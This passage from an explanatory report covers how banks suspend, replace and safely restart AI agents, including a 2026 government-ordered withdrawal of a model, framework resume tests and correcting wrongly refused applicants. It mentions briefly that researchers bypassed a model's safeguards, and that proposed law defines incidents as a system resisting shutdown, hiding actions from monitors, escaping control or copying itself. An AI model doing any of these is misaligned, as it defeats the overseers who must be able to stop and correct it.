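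The bank also needs staff to answer customers' calls about the notices. If it writes to 3,800 customers at once and a tenth of them call within two hours, for six minutes each, it needs 19 people on the phones for those two hours, out of the 30 who are supposed to be handling the cases. It could send the notices in batches, starting with the customers whose cases are most urgent, and answer common questions in the first message.

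### Do reporting duties discourage early suspension?

A manager who sees three duplicate payments might reason that the agent will probably recover, while suspending it would stop the service, trigger reports to several authorities and perhaps attract the press. The rules partly support this reasoning, because a two-hour outage of a payment service counts toward DORA's thresholds, while a faulty agent that pays most people correctly for the same period may not. Four of the 35 commenters on the US agencies' proposed 36-hour rule opposed it, partly because they thought it might impede banks' response to incidents.

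The usual reply is that a late suspension leaves more to report. Suppose the fault duplicates five payments an hour, averaging $15,000 each. If the bank suspends the agent at 10:00, it has made three duplicate payments worth $45,000. If it waits until 14:00, it has made 23 worth $345,000, with many more recipients to contact and a greater chance of passing the reporting thresholds. It must also explain why it let the agent run for four hours after noticing the problem. Under FCA rules, a firm does not have to file an incident report if it contains a problem before the problem meets a threshold.

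This reply is convincing when the fault is real, but less so for false alarms. A bank can be right to suspend an agent that is probably working, so many suspensions will turn out to be unnecessary. Any of them could still disrupt a service and require the bank to file a report it would otherwise have avoided. The US agencies reduce this burden by generally taking no action against a bank that reports an incident by mistake, and DORA allows a bank to reclassify a major incident as non-major.

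Reporting duties may affect when banks classify an incident more than when they suspend the agent. Under DORA, a bank that becomes aware of an incident at 10:00 on Tuesday and classifies it as major at 08:00 on Wednesday must report it by 10:00 that day, 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the bank instead classifies the incident at 10:30 on Wednesday, it has four hours from classification, until 14:30, to report. Supervisors can ask why classification took so long, and a bank can answer more easily if it has recorded the time and reason for each step.

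A quick fallback removes much of the conflict. If staff can take over payments within ten minutes, a false alarm barely disrupts the service, and the manager can suspend the agent without causing a reportable incident.

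## When the supplier or a government switches the model off

A bank needs a quick fallback even more when someone else halts its agent. A supplier can withdraw a model for technical, commercial or legal reasons, and the bank may find out only when the agent's requests start to fail. The agent then has no time to finish work in progress, and the bank can't control when the model comes back.

When a supplier or government switches off the model, the harness usually keeps running, with its queues, passwords and connections, so the bank still has to suspend the agent formally, as it would in any outage. Some harnesses switch to another model automatically, so a model that nobody at the bank has tested could take over the open cases.

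### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the company received a US export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

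The order took effect immediately, when it was already late on Friday night in Frankfurt. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had earlier asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and that Anthropic's chief executive had declined. Anthropic publicly objected. If Sacks was right, Anthropic had some warning, but its customers still had none. They also had little reason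 to expect a compulsory withdrawal, because the president had just set up a voluntary scheme for vetting models before release (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and was due to return to the big cloud platforms later. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce", so a bank would be unwise to treat the episode as a one-off.

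The documented effects on business users are modest, mainly because Anthropic's other models stayed available:

- Amazon's cloud service revoked access to both models for all users in all regions, at Anthropic's request, according to the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).
- GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, on the day of the order, and apologised for the disruption.
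- Cosmic, a software vendor, moved every customer's agent from Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* claims "zero downtime".

Cosmic's claim is a vendor's account of its own service, and an agent can stay online while doing worse work. None of these reports describes a bank. Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, so few firms could have built much around it. Withdrawing a model that firms had used for a year would probably cause far more trouble.

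A bank that simply waited out the 19 days without the model could have missed legal deadlines. Suppose a US bank had been using Fable 5 to handle disputes, and a customer phoned on 12 June to report an unauthorised transfer. Allowing for the public holiday on 19 June, the deadline of ten business days fell on Monday 29 June, two days before the model returned. Any credit application that was already 12 days old on the day of the order would also have come due before the model returned.

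The next order might also affect customers less evenly. Everyone lost Fable 5 because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If suppliers build such controls, a similar order could cut off a bank in Frankfurt while its competitor in New York keeps its access.

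### What can replace the model

| Replacement | Outside halts it survives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same supplier | Withdrawal of a single model, as in June 2026 | Lost if the supplier fails or an order covers all its models |
| Model from a second supplier | Failure of the first supplier | Needs its own contract, prompts and tests, and other firms may rush to it on the same day |
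| Model the bank runs itself | Failure of any outside supplier | Needs hardware and specialists, and an order could still forbid the bank to use it |
| Fixed rules | Any order aimed at AI models | Suit only simple cases |
| People | All of these | Slow, and too few for a large queue |

A firm that buys the same model through two channels still depends on one supplier. A bank that bought Fable 5 both from Anthropic and through Amazon would have lost access through both. The "enhanced recovery" that Breeden raised, in which one bank takes over another's basic functions, would help little if both banks depended on the same model.

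The research firm Gartner advised customers not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback to an older model. It suggested ranking affected processes by importance, autonomy, reversibility and dependence on the model, and pausing any that could not tolerate lower quality or changes in safety behaviour or tool use. The hypothetical bank would probably switch instant payments to fixed rules immediately, have people handle urgent disputes and refusals, and use an older model to collect documents once someone has confirmed that it works. A second supplier is worth the expense mainly for work that people cannot cover for three weeks.

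An older model is the easiest substitute to prepare, but suppliers eventually retire it. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove six models from Copilot on 1 September, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and named a replacement for each. A firm whose tested standby was Opus 4.6 on Copilot would have had to choose and test another in August, even if its main agent was working normally.

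### A new model makes a different agent

Changing the model can change how an agent behaves even if its instructions, tools and permissions stay the same, because the model interprets the instructions. Given the instruction to "refer doubtful cases to a person", one model may refer 5% of applications and another 20%.

Totals can hide such differences. Suppose the bank gives 500 old credit applications to both models, and each refuses 100. If only 70 of the refusals are the same, 60 applicants, or 12%, would get a different answer. Staff need to compare the answers case by case and see who those 60 applicants are. They also need to test the new model on a copy of the payment system, because the model may fill in requests differently or retry sooner when a confirmation is late.

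Even the same model can change while it is switched off. Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. Anthropic says the filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and sends them to Opus 4.8. So if a bank's agent writes small programs to check spreadsheets, two models might work on one case. The harness should record which model answered each step.

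The old agent's saved state may not suit the new model either. Plain text usually transfers, including the customer's messages and the log of tool calls. Other parts may not:

- Some suppliers keep the conversation on their own servers, or return the model's reasoning in an encrypted form that only their service can use.
- Search indexes often store documents as lists of numbers produced by a particular model, and a different model's numbers do not match them.
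- A model with a smaller memory for text may have to drop the start of a long case, where the customer's original request is.

Loading an old checkpoint into a new model is risky even when the software accepts it. It is safer to stop the old run and have the new agent start each case from the handover record, the original documents and the log of payments already sent.

Because this testing takes days and an outside halt leaves no time for it, the bank has to approve the substitute while the main model is still working, and repeat the tests whenever either model changes. Many firms have probably not done this, since many have not even tested how to stop an agent. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

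### Exit plans and contracts

EU financial firms already have to plan for losing a technology supplier. Article 28 of DORA requires an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. This would almost certainly include the model behind a bank's payments agent. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its service to clients. It must also document and test the plan, and identify other suppliers or a way to do the work in-house.

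Under Article 30, the contract for such a service must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing it while the firm moves elsewhere. This works when a contract ends or a supplier retires a product, but no contract can make a supplier defy an export-control order. A transition period would not have helped firms using Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June. DORA's separate requirement for contingency measures matters more in a sudden halt, because the firm must plan to keep its business going without the supplier's help.

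The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC issued joint guidance for US banks on third-party relationships in 2023. It advises banks to consider, before they sign a contract, how they would move an activity to another supplier, bring it in-house or discontinue it, and to take more care over critical activities. Because the guidance is not binding, a US bank that wants a transition period has to negotiate one, and large AI suppliers may refuse.

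Besides the terms that let it stop the agent, a bank with some bargaining power should ask for these:

- **Notice.** The supplier gives a minimum period of notice for planned retirements. It should also tell the bank, where the law allows, when an authority asks it to withdraw a model. If Sacks's account is right, such a clause could have given customers some warning.
- **Export of state.** The bank can copy its conversations, logs and files at any time, in a format other software can read. A right to export that begins on termination may come too late.
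- **Wind-down.** The supplier keeps the model running for an agreed period if that is lawful. If it is not, the supplier asks the authority for permission to let customers finish urgent work.
- **Substitution.** The supplier offers another model at an agreed price, but does not switch the bank's agent to it without the bank's consent.

Many banks buy agents from software companies that rent the model from someone else. The bank then needs these terms from the software company, which can promise only what its own supplier has agreed to.

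### The US kill-switch bills

Export controls are an awkward tool for stopping a dangerous model because they govern who may use it. Several bills in Congress would create more direct powers or duties. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office.

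The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. They would have to be able to stop a system, cut off users' access or suspend particular accounts. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these after a "covered incident". Such an incident occurs when a system interferes with its own shutdown, hides its actions from monitors or escapes control, or when its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Disobeying an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

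The bill would give little protection to banks that depend on a model. After an order, the supplier must notify users "to the extent practicable" and tell them how the order might affect them. The secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and the option of moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version, when writing the general rules but not when issuing an individual order. An individual order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not require it to allow time to finish open work. The supplier must preserve the model and its technical records, but need not give customers their saved state. The supplier can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, though the order stays in force meanwhile, and the bill gives customers no similar right.

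The bill would probably not have authorised the June order, because a method of getting past safeguards that had led to no known harm is not a covered incident. The bill also would not limit the government's use of export controls, so a bank could face another sudden withdrawal like June's even if it passed.

The other bills are less developed. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but let companies decide whether to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track the bill on 16 September, asking whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. ITPro also lists a House bill with the same name and the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the US standards institute write guidance on controlling agents.

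None of these had become law by the end of September, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiations on a broader bill had stalled. Any bill that is not law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Immediate powers and essential services

The argument for an immediate shutdown is simple when a system is out of control. If it is attacking hospitals, giving banks an extra hour to drain their queues allows another hour of attacks. Advance notice might also reach the system itself. Even Anthropic, which objected to the June order, believes the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent legal process. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, took a similar view in MeriTalk, adding that such decisions need to be insulated from "impulse and political favoritism".

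Critics doubt that the power would be used well. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says a mandate could create "a false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's standard and going no further. The article also reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, but the draft text is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed it.

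The concern about essential services is stronger. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt dependent workflows overnight and harm the economy if the government triggered it too aggressively. A shutdown would also affect many firms at once, so they would compete for the same substitute models and temporary staff.

How much notice is reasonable depends on how fast the danger is growing. In June, according to Anthropic, other public models could already do what the government feared, so a few days' notice would have added little risk. A law could allow immediate orders in emergencies, such as when an agent is copying itself to new computers, and require a short wind-down in other cases. The government would explain its choice afterwards.

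Selective orders could also reduce the damage. The government let some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 before it lifted the controls, and the House bill would allow orders against particular accounts. Hospitals and payment systems could keep limited access under close monitoring while everyone else lost it. This would make sense if the danger came from certain users, but not if it came from the model itself, because a model that nobody can control would be especially dangerous in a bank's payment system.

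## Restarting the system and reviewing its earlier decisions

Once a withdrawn model is available again, or engineers have repaired a faulty agent, the bank can choose when to restart. Waiting takes up staff time, but a hasty restart could repeat the fault and add a second set of unfinished work to the first. The saved runs will also be out of date by then, because staff will have closed many of the agent's cases.

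### Conditions for a restart

The bank should write down its restart conditions before it needs them, because after two weeks of manual work everyone will be keen to switch the agent back on.

| Condition | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Cause found or contained | Engineers can reproduce the fault, or a control outside the agent would block the same harm |
| Fix tested | The repaired version handles correctly the situation that made the old one fail |
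| Outside records reconciled | Every action under way has a known outcome, or a named person is still pursuing it |
| Human-handled cases closed to the agent | No case that staff accepted remains in the agent's queue |
| Approvals and data rechecked | Approvals from before the halt have lapsed, and the agent reads balances and account details again |
| Consent | A named person has approved this version for a particular stage of the restart |

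The bank may never find the cause of a fault, particularly if it lies inside a supplier's model. If a payments agent has been paying invoices twice, the bank could still restart it behind a filter that rejects a second payment for the same invoice, because the filter would block duplicates whatever caused them. No such filter exists for an agent that is slightly unfair to some applicants, so that agent should stay off until someone finds the cause.

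Engineers should reproduce the fault before they test the fix. For example, if they think a payment agent treated late confirmations as failures, they can delay confirmations on a copy of the payment system and see whether the old version pays twice. If it doesn't, their theory is probably wrong, and a clean result from the new version is little evidence that the fix works. Knight Capital's staff made their losses worse by applying an untested fix.

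A supervisor who approved a payment at 9:52 on the Tuesday relied on the facts at that time, which may have changed before the restart. The simplest rule is to cancel every unused approval at the halt and make the agent ask again. Renewing 40 approvals at three minutes each takes two hours, which is a small loss compared with one wrong payment of $20,000.

Restarting should be harder than stopping. Several people should each have the authority to halt the agent on their own, since a false alarm mostly causes delay. A restart should need approval from both the system's owner and someone from the risk team, neither of whom wrote the fix. If an authority ordered the halt, the bank also needs to confirm that the order no longer applies.

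### Continuing a saved run or starting again

Resuming a saved run avoids repeating work, but it also carries forward whatever was wrong with the run. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents with one temporary failure per task, then either let them continue with an error notice or made them start over. The main model normally completes the 30 tasks, which included booking travel and managing files. After early failures, agents that started over finished 112 of 120 runs correctly, against 91 of 120 for those that continued. After late failures the gap narrowed, and both methods got 56 of 60 right when the failure was on the model's side.

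The difference between continuing and starting over was larger when the agent had taken a wrong step that the software accepted without reporting an error. In the runs where the agent did not correct itself, continuing worked in 3 of 13 cases and starting over worked in 12 of 13. The test was small, but it resembles a bank's situation more closely than a dropped connection does.

An agent may be more likely to err after a failed attempt because that attempt stays in the text it reads before its next step. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this by assuming a higher error rate per step after a failure. For example, an agent that errs on 2% of steps completes a ten-step task about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), but if the rate rises to 5% after a failure, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

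Agents are also poor at repairing mistakes they inherit. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) resumed 12 models from 129 saved states, each containing a real error that an agent had made. To succeed, a model had to correct the error, finish the task and, if there was a user, admit the error. The best model succeeded in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with specific repair guidance. Telling the models only that something had gone wrong barely helped. Some of the errors could not be fixed, so these figures understate how well models handle fixable ones. More worrying for a bank, in one group of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place. These uncorrected errors included some duplicate payments.

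An agent can go back part of the way instead of continuing or starting over. Panigrahy and colleagues also tried returning only to the start of the interrupted turn. After a late tool error, this gave 27 correct runs out of 30, compared with 24 for continuing and 28 for starting over. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment to the same moment, and reuses earlier results from the log instead of rerunning those steps.

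All of this favours starting afresh. However, when an agent started over in the experiments, the researchers also reset its tools to their original state, and a bank can't reset a payment system. Panigrahy and colleagues accept that tools with irreversible outside effects need further safeguards. A bank therefore has to begin the new run from reconciled records of what has already happened.

The new run also shouldn't receive too much information from the old one. On coding tasks, *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) found that a long written summary of an abandoned attempt made the next attempt follow the earlier approach too closely. The paper passed on the code changes instead. A bank could likewise withhold the old agent's reasoning and proposed decision from the new run.

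Starting a case afresh also has a drawback, which Wu and colleagues call retry amplification. If an agent approves a borderline application one time in five, someone who runs the case five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one approval. The bank should log every attempt and keep the first completed decision unless the fault could have affected it.

After an hour's planned pause, I would expect continuing to be fine for most cases.

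 After a suspected error or an intrusion, the bank should start its cases afresh.

### How agent frameworks resume

Either way, the bank depends on the framework, the toolkit on which its developers built the agent, to resume correctly. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, set out six properties that a framework should have:

- **Prefix continuation.** Work continues from the last saved point, with the state as it was then.
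- **Effect exactly-once.** An outside action, such as a payment, does not happen again because of an interruption, crash or resume.
- **Fork determinism.** If someone deliberately reopens a decision and gives a different answer, the new branch follows the new answer.
- **Checkpoint validity.** The framework rejects invalid data with an error instead of saving it.
- **Consume-once.** One approval permits one resume, and a stray repeat has no effect.
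- **Recovery determinism.** Two recoveries from identical records make the same choice about which steps to skip and which to repeat.

A framework that refused every resume would satisfy all six, so Khan also requires that work eventually finishes.

Khan tested five frameworks with small scripted workflows. Most tests used no language model, so random variation in a model's answers could not affect their results. The tests crashed the workflow or killed its process at chosen moments, and counted outside actions separately from the framework's own records.

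| Framework | Completed work | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Skips it after an ordinary wait for approval, but repeats it after a crash, contrary to its documentation | Ignores a second, different answer; saves invalid data silently |
| CrewAI | Repeats it after restoring a checkpoint, contrary to its documentation | Its own record can look correct after a repeat |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Repeats it under one of two approval methods, as its documentation warns | Follows each different answer correctly |
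| pydantic-graph | Does not repeat it, but cannot resume after a crash in the middle of a step | Rejects damaged saved data |
| AutoGen AgentChat | Does not repeat it when someone loads the same state twice | Rejects altered saved data |

The CrewAI result complicates reconciliation. If the repeated step charges a card, the customer pays twice but the workflow's own total stays correct, so the error appears only in the card company's records.

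The most serious finding for a bank is that LangGraph can repeat an approved action when several processes resume the same waiting approval at once. In all ten runs with two processes, both carried out the action. With 16 processes, one approval triggered the action 16 times. Across 400 runs with between 2 and 16 processes, the action should have happened 400 times but happened 2,628 times. LangGraph's saved state afterwards showed only one branch.

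The approval stayed usable while the approved step was running. When that step took two seconds, four processes arriving up to a second apart all acted on the approval. So if a bank restarts its agent on two servers and a payment step takes five seconds, both servers may use the same approval to make the payment.

Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in a shared database that accepts only one claim. It cut the number of actions to one in every run, including when the processes were on two machines, and blocked the other processes before they acted. An earlier version put the check where the framework saves the answer, and blocked the second process only after it had acted. The repair is off by default because LangGraph uses the same function to inspect a waiting case and to resume it. A clerk who only looked at the case could use up the claim unless the software marked the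 request as an inspection.

Khan also proves that software cannot always tell an accidental repeat from a deliberate request for a new branch if the two messages look identical. A bank should therefore give every approval request its own number and label any deliberate reopening.

The mathematical proofs cover Khan's specification and parts of the repair, but do not certify any of the frameworks. The tests show that the failures can happen in particular versions from July 2026, but not how often they happen in ordinary use. Khan did not test every property on every framework and does not claim that the six properties are complete. The tests also used a simple log instead of a real payment service, so a bank still needs idempotency keys at the payment system itself.

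A bank could instead use software designed for durable workflows. DBOS, one such product, passed all of Khan's tests but took 2.9 to 5 times as long to respond to an approval. The extra delay probably matters little when a supervisor takes ten minutes to approve.

### When it is safe to restore an old history

Even a framework with all six properties can restore a run that doesn't match what has happened since the checkpoint. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorises payment to a supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to look at another supplier. The restored run has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent might ask for approval again or buy a second laptop.

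Their method checks a proposed restore against a record that the agent cannot alter. The record must contain the task's steps and the outcomes it still requires, which requests refer to the same action, the authorisations the agent has already received, and which rules apply to a request made during the change. The researchers prove that a checker missing any one of these four will sometimes give the wrong answer. With all four, it finds every safe way to continue or proves that there is none. In tests with 2 to 128 possible outcomes, the checker took at most 53 milliseconds to accept a restore.

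The answer is valid only for the record as it stood at the time of the check, so the software has to check again if another request goes through in the meantime. The method also assumes that every action passes through the trusted software that keeps the record. That assumption fails when a bank suspends its agent and staff start paying people by other means. Before the bank relies on a check like this, it has to add everything staff did during the suspension to the record.

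### A payment that staff have already made

Suppose a supervisor approved an $18,500 payment to a packaging supplier at 9:52 on Tuesday 9 March, and the agent had not sent it by 10:00. Staff paid the supplier at 13:15 through the ordinary payment software. On Monday 15 March, engineers restore the saved run, which still lists the payment as approved and pending. Even an agent that was working correctly would then pay the supplier again, acting on a genuine approval.

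| Check | How it prevents the second payment | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Case status | The restart software removes cases that staff have closed | A clerk paid but forgot to close the case |
| Approval | The old approval lapsed at the halt, so the agent must ask again | The supervisor approves without looking |
| Ownership number | The payment system rejects the number the agent held before the halt | The restart gives the agent a current number by mistake |
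| Payment history | Software outside the agent searches for the same supplier, invoice and amount | Staff mistyped the invoice number |
| Idempotency key | The payment system recognises the invoice's key | Staff paid through a system that uses different keys |

In practice, failures in these checks are related. A clerk who types the wrong invoice number may well close the wrong case too. So if three of the checks each missed one duplicate in 20, all three would probably miss more than the one in 8,000 expected if their failures were unrelated.

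The payment history is the most direct evidence, but it is not enough alone. Staff might have refused to pay because the boxes arrived damaged. The history would then contain no payment, and an agent that relied only on it would pay for the damaged boxes. The case status would show the refusal, as long as staff recorded it.

When the software finds the earlier payment, it should mark the step as complete and attach the staff's payment reference. If it only blocks the request, the agent may treat the refusal as a failure and try another way to pay.

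### Restarting in stages

A bank can limit the damage from a failed fix by giving the agent its work back gradually. These are possible stages for an agent that normally receives 300 new cases a day:

| Stage | What the agent does | Move on when | Halt again if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Proposes decisions while staff do the work | Staff have compared 300 cases and can explain every serious difference | The agent tries to act, or the original fault returns |
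| Human approval | Acts only after a person agrees | Reviewers reject few proposals and catch deliberately planted errors | A proposal repeats the fault, or reviewers miss planted errors |
| Small share | Handles a random tenth of new cases alone | It has handled 150 cases over five days | It pays anyone twice, or makes eight or more wrong decisions |
| Full volume | Handles all new cases | | It passes any of the usual triggers, which the bank sets lower for the first month |

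The limit of eight is based on staff checking all 150 decisions and on 2% normally being wrong. At that rate, the agent would make three mistakes on average, and eight or more only about 1% of the time. If the fault has come back and 8% of decisions are wrong, the agent will reach the limit about 92% of the time. A single duplicate payment is also enough to halt the agent, because the bank suspended it for making duplicate payments.

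Each stage can miss faults that appear later. An agent that only observes sends no payments, so it never faces a late confirmation. With 14 payments in a batch instead of 140, confirmations may all arrive on time, so the fault may return only at full volume. Engineers should first test a full batch with delayed confirmations on a copy, and the fallback staff should stay available until the agent has completed a busy month-end.

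The bank should return new cases to the agent before old ones, because new cases have no history to reconcile. Staff should keep handling cases due in the next few days until the last stage of the restart, in case the bank has to halt the agent again.

### Finding the decisions the fault affected

Restarting a repaired agent does not help the people it wrongly refused before it was suspended. Correcting agents' work is common. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 business survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action.

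Suppose the credit agent had been reading weekly pay as fortnightly, which halved some applicants' calculated incomes. Staff noticed the error on 9 March, but someone last confirmed that the agent was reading payslips correctly on the evening of Friday 19 February, so the affected period starts that evening. It ends when the last affected decision left the bank, which may be after the halt if staff released letters from the queue. Staff should also check a sample of decisions from before 19 February and move the start back if they find the same error.

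At 200 credit decisions a day, the 11 full working days before the halt contain 2,200 decisions. Staff should search these by the documents the agent read, because the fault affected approved loans as well as refusals. If 60% of applicants sent payslips, 1,320 decisions need checking. If the agent refused a fifth of those, a search limited to refusals would find 264 and miss everyone who got a smaller loan or a higher interest rate. Applicants who gave up partway may have no decision, so staff also need to search withdrawn applications.

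At 20 minutes each, the 1,320 checks would take one person 55 working days. The 264 refusals would take 11 days and should come first because those applicants may still need the money. The repaired agent can help find likely errors, but a person should confirm each correction because the models in the study by Dokme and colleagues rarely repaired an error completely.

### Correcting records and compensating people

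The bank should keep the original decision as evidence and add the corrected one beside it. It also has to trace where the wrong income figure was used or sent. If the agent saved it in the customer's file, the next review of that customer's credit limit will use it, even though the agent now reads payslips correctly. Anyone outside the bank who received the wrong figure needs the correction too.

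The bank should give an applicant it wrongly refused a new decision without requiring another application, and send a letter that replaces the false reason with an accurate explanation. It may also need to compensate the applicant. Suppose the applicant should have been lent $15,000 over four years at 5%, but borrowed it elsewhere at 9%. The extra interest comes to about $1,340. The bank should offer to pay this without waiting for a complaint, because otherwise the money will go mainly to the customers who are best at complaining.

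Borderline cases are harder, because nobody can be sure what a working agent would have decided. The bank could pay in proportion to the chance of approval, so that someone with a 60% chance gets 60% of the loss. This is fair on average, but it underpays everyone who would have been approved. Paying the full loss whenever approval was more likely than not is easier to explain, and it is reasonable for the bank to bear the cost of an uncertainty it created.

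Some customers will have gained from a mistake. A bank that lent someone too much should not demand the money back at once, since the customer may have spent it in good faith. The bank could reduce the interest and agree on a longer repayment period.

The review need not finish before the restart, but both require the same experienced staff. If the bank has too few for both, it should keep the agent on a small share of cases until they have rechecked the refusals. If they find a second kind of error that the fix does not cover, the bank should halt the agent again.
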